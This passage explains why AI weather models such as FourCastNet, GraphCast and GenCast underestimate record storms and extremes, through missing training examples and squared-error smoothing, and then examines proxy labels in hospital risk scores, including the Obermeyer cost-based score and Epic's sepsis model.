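20² × 0.00025 × 0.05 = 0.005 hPa²

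If the root-mean-square error was 3 hPa before, it is now 3.001 hPa. Averaging over the tropics alone, which cover half of the Earth's surface, only doubles the effect on the squared error. Developers who chose between the versions by global score would have had almost no reason to prefer the one that could forecast a Category 5 hurricane.

### Transfer from one ocean to another

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than the version trained without any strong storms. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested there, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. Without strong Pacific storms, FourCastNet matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms. This is a demanding case because the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong storms in the data, compared with only about 9% for the North Atlantic.

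FourCastNet could therefore transfer what it had learned between oceans, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Even without strong tropical storms, the training data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but learning from these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues explain that the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature contrasts between air masses, and low pressure there often comes with light winds.

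The full version had not learned all the physics of hurricanes either. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, g the acceleration of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Forecasts from both the full version and the one without strong storms violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the full version was no more consistent overall. Its advantage came from having examples of strong storms, and the researchers doubt that forcing the model to obey the balance would replace those examples.

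### Dubai's record rainfall

Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether newer AI models had forecast it. In ERA5, rainfall averaged 60 mm in 12 hours over the area around the city, and the maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

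GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast 55 mm of rain five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. AIFS also forecast the storm well. FuXi, another AI model, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The success was not unique to AI, since ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately.

GraphCast may not have been extrapolating, because its training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. To test whether the forecast depended on them, the researchers continued training GraphCast on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm. The forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global scores over 72 test dates in 2024 barely changed.

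This supports the idea that GraphCast had transferred its experience from other regions, which the researchers call *translocation*. One likely reason is that the network applies many of the same parameters everywhere, so training on a storm in Florida also changes the forecast for Dubai. But the evidence is weaker than in the hurricane experiment, because the altered data paired storms that had produced heavy rain with a false, lower amount instead of simply lacking heavy rain. This could have reduced the forecast for Dubai even if the model had some ability to extrapolate.

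GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall near the top of the global range. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the cause is smoothing, which training on squared error encourages. Missing examples cannot explain the error, because the training data contained heavier rain.

### Underfitting in one region of the inputs

All the versions of FourCastNet had the same design and cost function, so neither can explain why one version failed. The full version could represent a Category 5 storm, so the network was large enough. Overfitting is also unlikely, because the version trained without strong storms was as good as the full version at forecasting ordinary weather from later years. It had not learned how strong tropical storms develop, which means it underfitted one small region of the possible inputs while fitting the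 rest well.

The model's average training cost was presumably low, so this is underfitting only in the broader sense that covers rare inputs. One could also call it covariate shift. Under either description, the remedy is to add examples of strong storms, or of other storms that behave like them. Adding more ordinary weather would not help, and neither would giving strong storms more weight in the cost function, because the training data contained none.

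### Whether the result applies to current models

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of the model in May 2026. Sun and colleagues chose it because it took much less compute to train than newer models. They expect the result to hold for current models because those also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. They also cite a comparison in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models.

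The Dubai study gives some support for this, because it found that GraphCast also relied on examples from elsewhere. NOAA still uses a version of GraphCast in its AI ensemble, according to its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found that AI models consistently forecast tropical cyclone tracks well but were weaker on intensity. They also warn that the newest ensemble models have had few independent tests, and researchers still dispute how well such models handle record-breaking weather.

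The objection therefore has some merit. Other models of this kind probably also extrapolate poorly, but FourCastNet's errors don't show how large theirs would be. Repeating the experiment on a current model would test this directly, but Sun and colleagues considered that too expensive for GraphCast.

Today's services train their models on data that include Category 5 hurricanes, so the experiment also does not imply that they will miss the next one. The danger is a *gray swan*, the researchers' term for an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. If a storm is unprecedented in one ocean but has equivalents in another, a model may be able to forecast it by transferring what it learned from those equivalents. A storm stronger than any on record worldwide is harder to forecast. The experiment may overstate the error for a storm that breaks the record only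 slightly, because it required the model to go at least 18 hPa beyond its training data.

### Leaving the extremes out

Developers could use the same experiment to test other models. They would remove the most extreme events of one kind from the training data, retrain from random parameters, and test the model on the removed events or on later ones of similar strength. As a control, they would train another version with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed. Holding out the unusual winter of 2003–04 would have tested Google Flu Trends in the same way.

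FourCastNet is trained to predict the next two snapshots, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong storm. They had to train the model from scratch because an existing model's parameters would already reflect the storms.

The test therefore requires a lot of computing. Training one copy of FourCastNet took about seven days on four A100 processors, so all 25 copies required about 700 processor-days. A smaller test, with five copies each of the full, random-removal and no-strong-storms versions, would take about 420 processor-days. Sun and colleagues note that such experiments are uncommon because developers usually use their computing resources to improve forecasts. Training an existing model further on altered data, as in the Dubai study, takes much less computing but gives less conclusive evidence.

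The test also evaluates a training method rather than the exact model that goes into service. A weather service would want its final model to learn from every available storm, so it would put the strongest storms back into the training data. A poor test result would then suggest that the final model might fail on storms stronger than any on record, but it wouldn't measure that failure directly.

### Making storms that have not happened

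To test a model beyond the complete record, researchers need storms that have never occurred. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, create them by changing the past slightly. They use NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned corrections and lets a computer calculate how each part of the starting conditions affects the forecast. The computer keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the starting weather to lower a cost:

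cost = (forecast − target)² + penalty for large changes + penalty for sudden initial jumps

The target is a very intense storm at a chosen place and time. The first penalty keeps the starting weather close to what happened, and the second suppresses unrealistic noise.

Hakim and Agrawal applied this to Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022. After 1,000 rounds of small adjustments, the simulated storm turned west towards the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with about 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane. The method produced similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

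The grid used in the search was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Simulations from the same starting conditions on a finer grid still produced a 929 hPa storm, stronger than Sandy. The method gives no probability for the storms it creates. When the researchers changed Fiona's starting conditions at random 1,000 times, by similar amounts, none of the changes produced anything close to the artificial storm.

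Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, present a method that does estimate probabilities. They run 400 simulations of a physics-based climate model and use a fast AI model to forecast which ones are heading towards a heat wave. At regular intervals they duplicate those simulations and stop others, keeping track of how this changes the probabilities. For heat waves over France and the US Midwest, the method gave accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. With the same amount of computation, ordinary simulation gave accurate estimates only for events as rare as about once in 50 years. The AI model on its own, trained on 100 simulated years, gave inaccurate frequencies even for heat waves expected every few decades.

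Lancelin and colleagues propose using these artificial extremes both to train AI models and to check them, and suggest extending the method to tropical cyclones. Developers would need to keep the extremes used for training separate from those used for checking. An artificial storm has no observed outcome, so the correct answer has to come from a physics-based simulation. The test can therefore be no more realistic than the physics model behind that simulation.

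## Weather forecasts trained to minimise squared error

The altered FourCastNet could not forecast strong hurricanes because its training data lacked examples of them. But AI weather models also tend to make storms too weak when their training data contain many storms as strong as the one being forecast. One cause is the cost function. GraphCast and many other early models were trained to minimise squared error, which favours a forecast that averages the possible outcomes and is therefore smoother than real weather. The braking model that averaged wet and dry stops had the same fault. In 2026 researchers disagreed about how much of the models' trouble with extreme weather comes from this averaging and how much from a failure to extrapolate.

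### Why squared error weakens storms

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the effect for a single quantity, such as the wind speed at one place. Let Y be the outcome and X the forecast, both in standard units: departures from the average, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Y then has a standard deviation of 1. If X has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with Y, the expected squared error is

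E(X − Y)² = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

This equals (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ², so for a given correlation it is smallest when σ = ρ. The forecast that minimises the error therefore varies less than the weather unless it is perfect (ρ = 1). If ρ is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an expected error of 0.80. Shrinking every departure from the average by 40% cuts the error to 0.64. The correlation with the outcome is still 0.6, so the shrunken forecast has a lower error without containing any new information about the weather.

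Forecasts fall furthest short when outcomes are extreme. If forecasts and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, the average forecast for an outcome of size y is σρy. When the outcome is 3 standard units above normal, the realistic forecast averages 1.8 and the shrunken one 1.08. Even the realistic forecast falls short on average, because an extreme outcome is usually partly a surprise.

Meteorologists call a related problem the *double penalty*. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of two neighbouring grid squares, A or B, with equal probability. The table gives the total squared error over both squares.

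| Forecast | Storm in A | Storm in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in A | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half-strength wind in both squares | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Forecasting a full-strength storm in the wrong square adds 800 to the squared error, 400 for missing the real storm and 400 for predicting one where there was none. Forecasting no storm has the same average error as forecasting a full-strength storm with an even chance of being in the right place. Forecasting a weak, spread-out storm gives the lowest average error, even though such a storm will certainly not occur.

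A weather map combines patterns of many sizes, and the derivation applies to each size separately. Patterns thousands of kilometres across are predictable several days ahead, so training on squared error leaves them nearly intact. Smaller patterns are less predictable and shrink more, and the shrinkage increases with the length of the forecast. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, but its strength lies in a compact core, so a smoothed forecast can put the hurricane in the right place and still make it too weak. Subich and colleagues tested the derivation during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the model's variability closely followed its correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts.

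### A cost function that keeps storms strong

The expected squared error can also be written as

σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first term penalises the wrong amount of variability and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. Because σ multiplies the second term, a model can lower it simply by forecasting weaker weather. Subich and colleagues closed this route by changing the multiplier:

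modified cost = (σ − 1)² + 2 × max(σ², 1) × (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the cost function still gives 0.80 for the realistic forecast, but it now gives 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96 for the shrunken one. Its minimum is at σ = 1 whatever the correlation, and the only other way to reduce its value is to place the weather more accurately. The full version calculates this value for each size of pattern and adds up the results.

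The researchers then continued training the published GraphCast model with the modified cost function. This took about 26 days of processor time, compared with roughly a year for training a similar-sized model from scratch. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy in patterns about 1,250 km across, and more in smaller ones. The retrained model was realistic down to about 160 km. The two *effective resolution* figures measure different faults, because the original model had too little fine detail while the retrained model had slightly too much below 160 km in long forecasts.

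Both versions forecast Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Across tropical cyclones from June to September 2022, the two versions had the same position errors. The original's storms became weaker the further ahead it forecast, while the retrained model's stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's estimates of the weather.

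As a control, Subich and colleagues gave GraphCast the same extra training with ordinary squared error. Its forecasts remained too smooth, which supports the diagnosis. They also tried absolute error, which helped only moderately. The modified cost function made short-range rainfall forecasts slightly worse, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, so it does not fit the assumptions behind the formula.

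Squared error also does much less damage when the model trains only on short forecasts. ECMWF trains its AIFS model in two stages, first on single six-hour steps and then on chains of steps up to 72 hours long. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) used squared error to train two versions, one with the chains and one on single steps in both stages. The version with chains made cyclones far too weak, but the single-step version forecast their central pressure better than ECMWF's physics-based model beyond 36 hours. In four-day forecasts of Cyclone Mocha's pressure on 13 May 2023, the single-step version predicted 946 hPa and the version with chains predicted 971 hPa. The observed value was 944 hPa.

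The derivation explains this result. Over six hours even small patterns are fairly predictable, so ρ is close to 1 and shrinking them barely reduces the squared error. Over 72 hours, shrinking them reduces it much more. But training on chains of steps also improved the standard accuracy scores, so a developer choosing between the versions by those scores would have picked the one with weaker cyclones.

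### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The case that AI models cannot extrapolate is based on record-breaking temperatures and winds as well as hurricanes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, for each calendar month at each of about 244,000 points on land. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model.

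Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme most of them were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the local record. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin for heat and wind records, and barely changed for cold records.

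Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts for 2018. They also found it for 2020 when they tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for operational use against the same data as HRES. However, the records are not all independent evidence, because a single heat wave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

Selecting cases by their outcome also creates a bias that statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. A model that exaggerated every hot day would do well on a test made up only of record heat, which would leave out its false alarms. The researchers added a test that counts false alarms. They adjusted the forecasts up or down in steps, and at each step measured the share of actual records that the model predicted and the share of its predicted records that were real. HRES had a better trade-off between the two than any of the three AI models.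 This is important evidence for the researchers' view, because raising all the forecasts largely compensates for a model that is merely too cautious.

### The objection that the models forecast a mean

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison is unfair. A model trained on squared error estimates the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. On this view, the mild forecasts result from the cost function and do not show that the model has failed to learn about extremes.

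Under the formulas above, a single run with realistic variability (σ = 1) and a correlation of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.20. A forecast of the mean, which has σ = ρ, has the same expected error if ρ² = 0.8. When the outcome is 3 standard units above normal, the single run is too low by 0.3 on average and the mean by 0.6. One model can therefore underestimate extremes by twice as much as another with the same overall score, even if neither has trouble extrapolating. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to the outcome's distance from normal, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found does not prove that the models have a cap.

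Averaging explains GraphCast's errors on wind better than its errors on heat. Subich and colleagues compared five-day forecasts with measurements at North American weather stations and found that the original GraphCast forecast winds that were too weak at every percentile. Its distribution of temperatures was realistic even at the extremes and hardly changed after retraining, probably because temperature near the ground depends strongly on elevation, which the model is given exactly. The extremes at these stations were mostly milder than records, but the result suggests that averaging is not the main reason GraphCast missed record heat.

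Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap between HRES and the AI models in the shortest forecasts. A day or two ahead, the possible outcomes are close together, so their mean should differ little from a single run. This also suggests that predicting the mean does not explain the gap at that range.

Wessel and colleagues offer further evidence from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error, which they attribute to HRES being a single run. That can't be the whole explanation, because if HRES were simply one more possible outcome, it would be warmer than the ensemble's average only about half of the time. HRES also used a finer grid than the ensemble that year, and the data used to score the forecasts was on that same finer grid.

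They also cite two recent studies in which deterministic AI forecasts, once statistically corrected, contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones. This conflicts with the trade-off Zhang and colleagues measured, so the disagreement over these older models is unresolved.

### Training on a probabilistic score

A model can avoid averaging if it produces an ensemble of possible outcomes and trains on a cost function for the whole ensemble. The usual choice is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

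CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − other member|

*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclone forecasts, explains that the first term measures accuracy and the second measures spread. A lower score is better, so the formula rewards members for being close to the outcome and for differing from one another.

Suppose that a storm's peak wind tomorrow will be either 30 or 50 m/s, with equal probability, and that the ensemble is large.

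| Ensemble | CRPS if 30 m/s | CRPS if 50 m/s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member at 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Every member at 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Half at 30, half at 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the members are 10 m/s from the outcome on average. Two members picked at random differ by 20 m/s half the time, so their average difference is also 10 m/s, and the score is 10 − 5 = 5. A single forecast of 40 m/s would minimise the expected squared error, but the ensemble that gives both possible outcomes their true probabilities has a better CRPS.

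This advantage is very small for rare events. If the chance of 50 m/s is p, an ensemble with the right share of members at 50 m/s has an average score of 20p(1 − p), and one with every member at 30 m/s averages 20p. For p = 10% the scores are 1.8 and 2.0. For p = 1% they are 0.198 and 0.200, so leaving out the stronger storm raises the score by only 1%. The right ensemble still minimises the average CRPS, but training on CRPS may do little to correct a model that ignores rare extremes.

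Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, is trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), calculated separately for each variable and location. The company's earlier ensemble model, GenCast, learns to turn random noise into a plausible weather state in a series of small steps. Its training uses squared error to measure how well the model removes noise, but each finished forecast is one possible outcome rather than an average of many. Whether squared error smooths a forecast therefore depends on how training uses it.

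### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested both models on temperatures over land in 2022, with forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Weather services routinely apply such corrections.

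The table's second and third rows are for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Raw physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
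| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score over raw physics ensemble | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

A forecaster relying on the raw physics ensemble would have had no warning from any member for about four in ten records. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every member's forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, had given such a temperature a substantial probability. The AI ensembles were not better everywhere, and their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

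The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, so simple statistics can repair much of the raw ensemble's problem. However, the corrected ensemble missed so few partly because it predicted too many records. Both AI models still had clearly better Brier scores, which penalise such false alarms.

These results depend on which dataset is used as truth, because each AI model had learned the peculiarities of its own training data. The figures in the table use ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost their consistent lead, and the raw physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. The pattern was reversed in 2020 for an older version of GenCast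 trained only on ERA5, which clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all when scored against the operational analysis.

Weather stations provide a more neutral test, although both datasets also use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the raw physics ensemble. The AI models' advantage was much smaller than in the main comparison.

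Wessel and colleagues show that AI ensembles gave better warnings of record heat in 2022 than the physics ensemble then in use. This leaves open the broader question Zhang and colleagues raised, whether AI models extrapolate poorly, since a model could do so and still beat an ensemble with too little spread. Wessel and colleagues also tested only heat in a single year, and averaging should do the most harm to wind forecasts.

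### Better storm tracks, weaker winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 53 tropical cyclones from 2025. For the track comparison, they kept the 41 storms that appeared in enough members of every ensemble. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it had placed where the storm actually went. WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and GenCast on 78%.

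Both AI models nevertheless underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis on average. A better CRPS did not guarantee more accurate peak winds. WeatherNext 2 had a better CRPS around the cyclones than GenCast but underestimated their peak winds by about as much. In an earlier set of storms, from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS than a third AI model, FourCastNet 3, but a larger error in peak wind.

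The forecast winds may be too weak because the winds in the training labels are too weak. Both models were trained first on ERA5, in which cyclones are weaker than in reality, and then for a shorter period on ECMWF's operational analysis, in which the winds are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the forecast storms still resembled those in ERA5. If the labels are the cause, a better cost function would not help, because even a perfect fit to them would give storms that are too weak. The researchers did not retrain the models on other data, so their results cannot confirm this explanation. They also included only cyclones that really formed, so they could not count false alarms.

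Forecast winds are also too weak outside the tropics. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 storms through the winter of 2023–24 in seven AI models for *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026). The models predicted the storms' paths about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based forecast. However, they tended to underestimate the peak winds near the surface, according to a conference abstract by the same team, *Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026).

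### Google DeepMind's record in the 2026 hurricane season

WeatherNext Cyclones, the model that Google DeepMind supplies to hurricane forecasters, also learns from better labels. It was trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones, according to the abstract of its research paper, reproduced in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. The model predicts each storm's track, strength and size, and on storms from 2023 to 2025 its forecasts were as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes this as an extra day of warning.

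Forecasts issued during a hurricane season are a stronger test than forecasts of past storms, because nobody can adjust the model to outcomes that have not happened yet. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports one model's results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. On storm strength it only matched the official forecasts, and the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

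The first Atlantic hurricane of the season, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first forecast one towards Louisiana. The DeepMind model's track errors for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were much lower than any competitor's, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. Such shifts make it harder to decide whether to evacuate.

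Models that learn only from gridded weather data predict cyclone strength much less accurately than the official forecasts do. ECMWF's AIFS underestimated the winds of cyclones in 2025 by almost 29 knots (15 m/s) on average. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, attribute this to both the coarse grid and the training method. They trained a second, smaller model on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 to predict the errors in AIFS, and tested it on cyclones from 2025. The average bias fell to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23. AIFS's forecasts must therefore have contained much of the information needed to predict a storm's strength, even though the winds they predicted were far too weak.

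The correction does not yet cover the AIFS ensemble, and Lowry advised forecasters to remain wary of its weak hurricanes in 2026. The ensemble is trained on CRPS, so its weak hurricanes are further evidence that a probabilistic cost function does not by itself produce realistic storms.

A model trained on recorded cyclones can also overfit, because there are few of them. Google DeepMind's next model, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), is larger and predicts the track and strength of cyclones slightly more accurately, but its ensemble tends to have too little spread in strength and size. The paper suggests that the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data.

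### Checking variability as well as error

Smoothing affects ordinary weather too, so developers can detect it before deployment much more easily than a lack of strong hurricanes in the training data. They can compare the variability of the forecasts with that of the real weather for each size of weather pattern, as Subich and colleagues did, or compare the percentiles of forecast wind with station measurements. An average error score will not reveal smoothing, because smoothing lowers the score.

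It is harder to tell whether a model misses a record because it averages over possible outcomes or because it cannot extrapolate. One test would be to run the original GraphCast and the version retrained with the modified cost on records set since 2021. Both have the same design and original training data. If the retrained version forecast record winds at nearly full strength, the cost function would be the main cause of the original's errors. Any remaining shortfall, beyond what is unavoidable when the outcome is unpredictable, would point to poor extrapolation or to weak winds in the training data.

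## Hospital risk scores trained on the wrong label

Hospitals often have no record of what they want to predict, such as how much care each patient needs or when an infection became dangerous, so developers train models on a proxy, such as a bill or a doctor's order. Weather models, by contrast, learn from labels that measure the right thing, such as wind, even if the recorded values are sometimes too low.

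Two widely used American products each relied on a poor proxy. One predicted spending, but health systems needed to know who was ill. The other was meant to warn of sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, but its label and inputs partly reflected what doctors already suspected. The wrong label explains most of the first product's failure but only part of the second's.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

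Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use a commercial score to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such score, which affects millions of patients. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how it worked. It used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctors considered whether the programme would help.

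The label was the cost of the patient's care. Sick people generally cost more, so this seems a sensible proxy, but cost also depends on how much care a person gets:

cost = illness × spending per unit of illness

Because access to care is unequal, the United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Healthcare Dive reports an average difference of $1,801 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient. A larger dataset or a more flexible model would only reproduce this gap more accurately.

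Obermeyer and colleagues had records for nearly 50,000 patients of a large teaching hospital, so they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health-policy foundation. If spending were proportional to the number of illnesses, this gap would mean about 21% less spending per illness for Black patients (3.8 ÷ 4.8 = 0.79). Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure. These clinical measurements strengthen the evidence that Black patients were sicker at the same score, because a count of recorded illnesses is itself a proxy and misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

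Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5% if the programme removed the disparity in illness. The 46.5% figure describes an ideal enrolment, not the result of a retrained model.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a version that predicted a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions, and the excess fell by more than 80%. Because the label was the main difference between the two versions, this is good evidence that the original label caused most of the disparity.

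Testing the score against cost, its training label, could not have revealed the problem. Powers told HMP Global Learning Network that the score predicted cost adequately for both Black and white patients, so it would have passed a held-out test against costs, even if each group had been tested separately. To find the problem, testers had to compare the scores with a measure of health. Cost can be the right label for other purposes, such as drawing up an insurer's budget for next year.

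### How Epic built its first sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Each hour of delay in treatment is linked to a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). A warning is most useful if it arrives before doctors recognise the sepsis themselves.

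Epic Systems sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which reads a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and calculates a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

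log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, each x is an item from the record and each β is a weight. The penalty keeps the weights small, as Elastic Net did for Google Flu Trends. Epic trained the model on records from three health-care organisations and advised hospitals to set the alert threshold at a score between 5 and 8.

University of Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains two weaknesses of the label in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also took the onset of sepsis to be when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh says Epic built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians".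 The label therefore probably left out cases that clinicians missed.

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. If such an order had a weight of 1.5, an invented figure, it would multiply the estimated odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raise an estimate of 2% to about 8%, although nothing in the patient's body had changed. The order predicts the label very well because both come from the same doctor's decision. Researchers call this *label leakage*. Like the side markers on the chest X-rays, the order is a shortcut, and it fails before the doctor suspects anything, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

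### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

In 2021, Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the CDC, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests.

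With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. Like the spending score, the model predicted its developer's label much better than the outcome that mattered to the hospital.

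Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Healthcare IT News, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have given doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, and that even in this test the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

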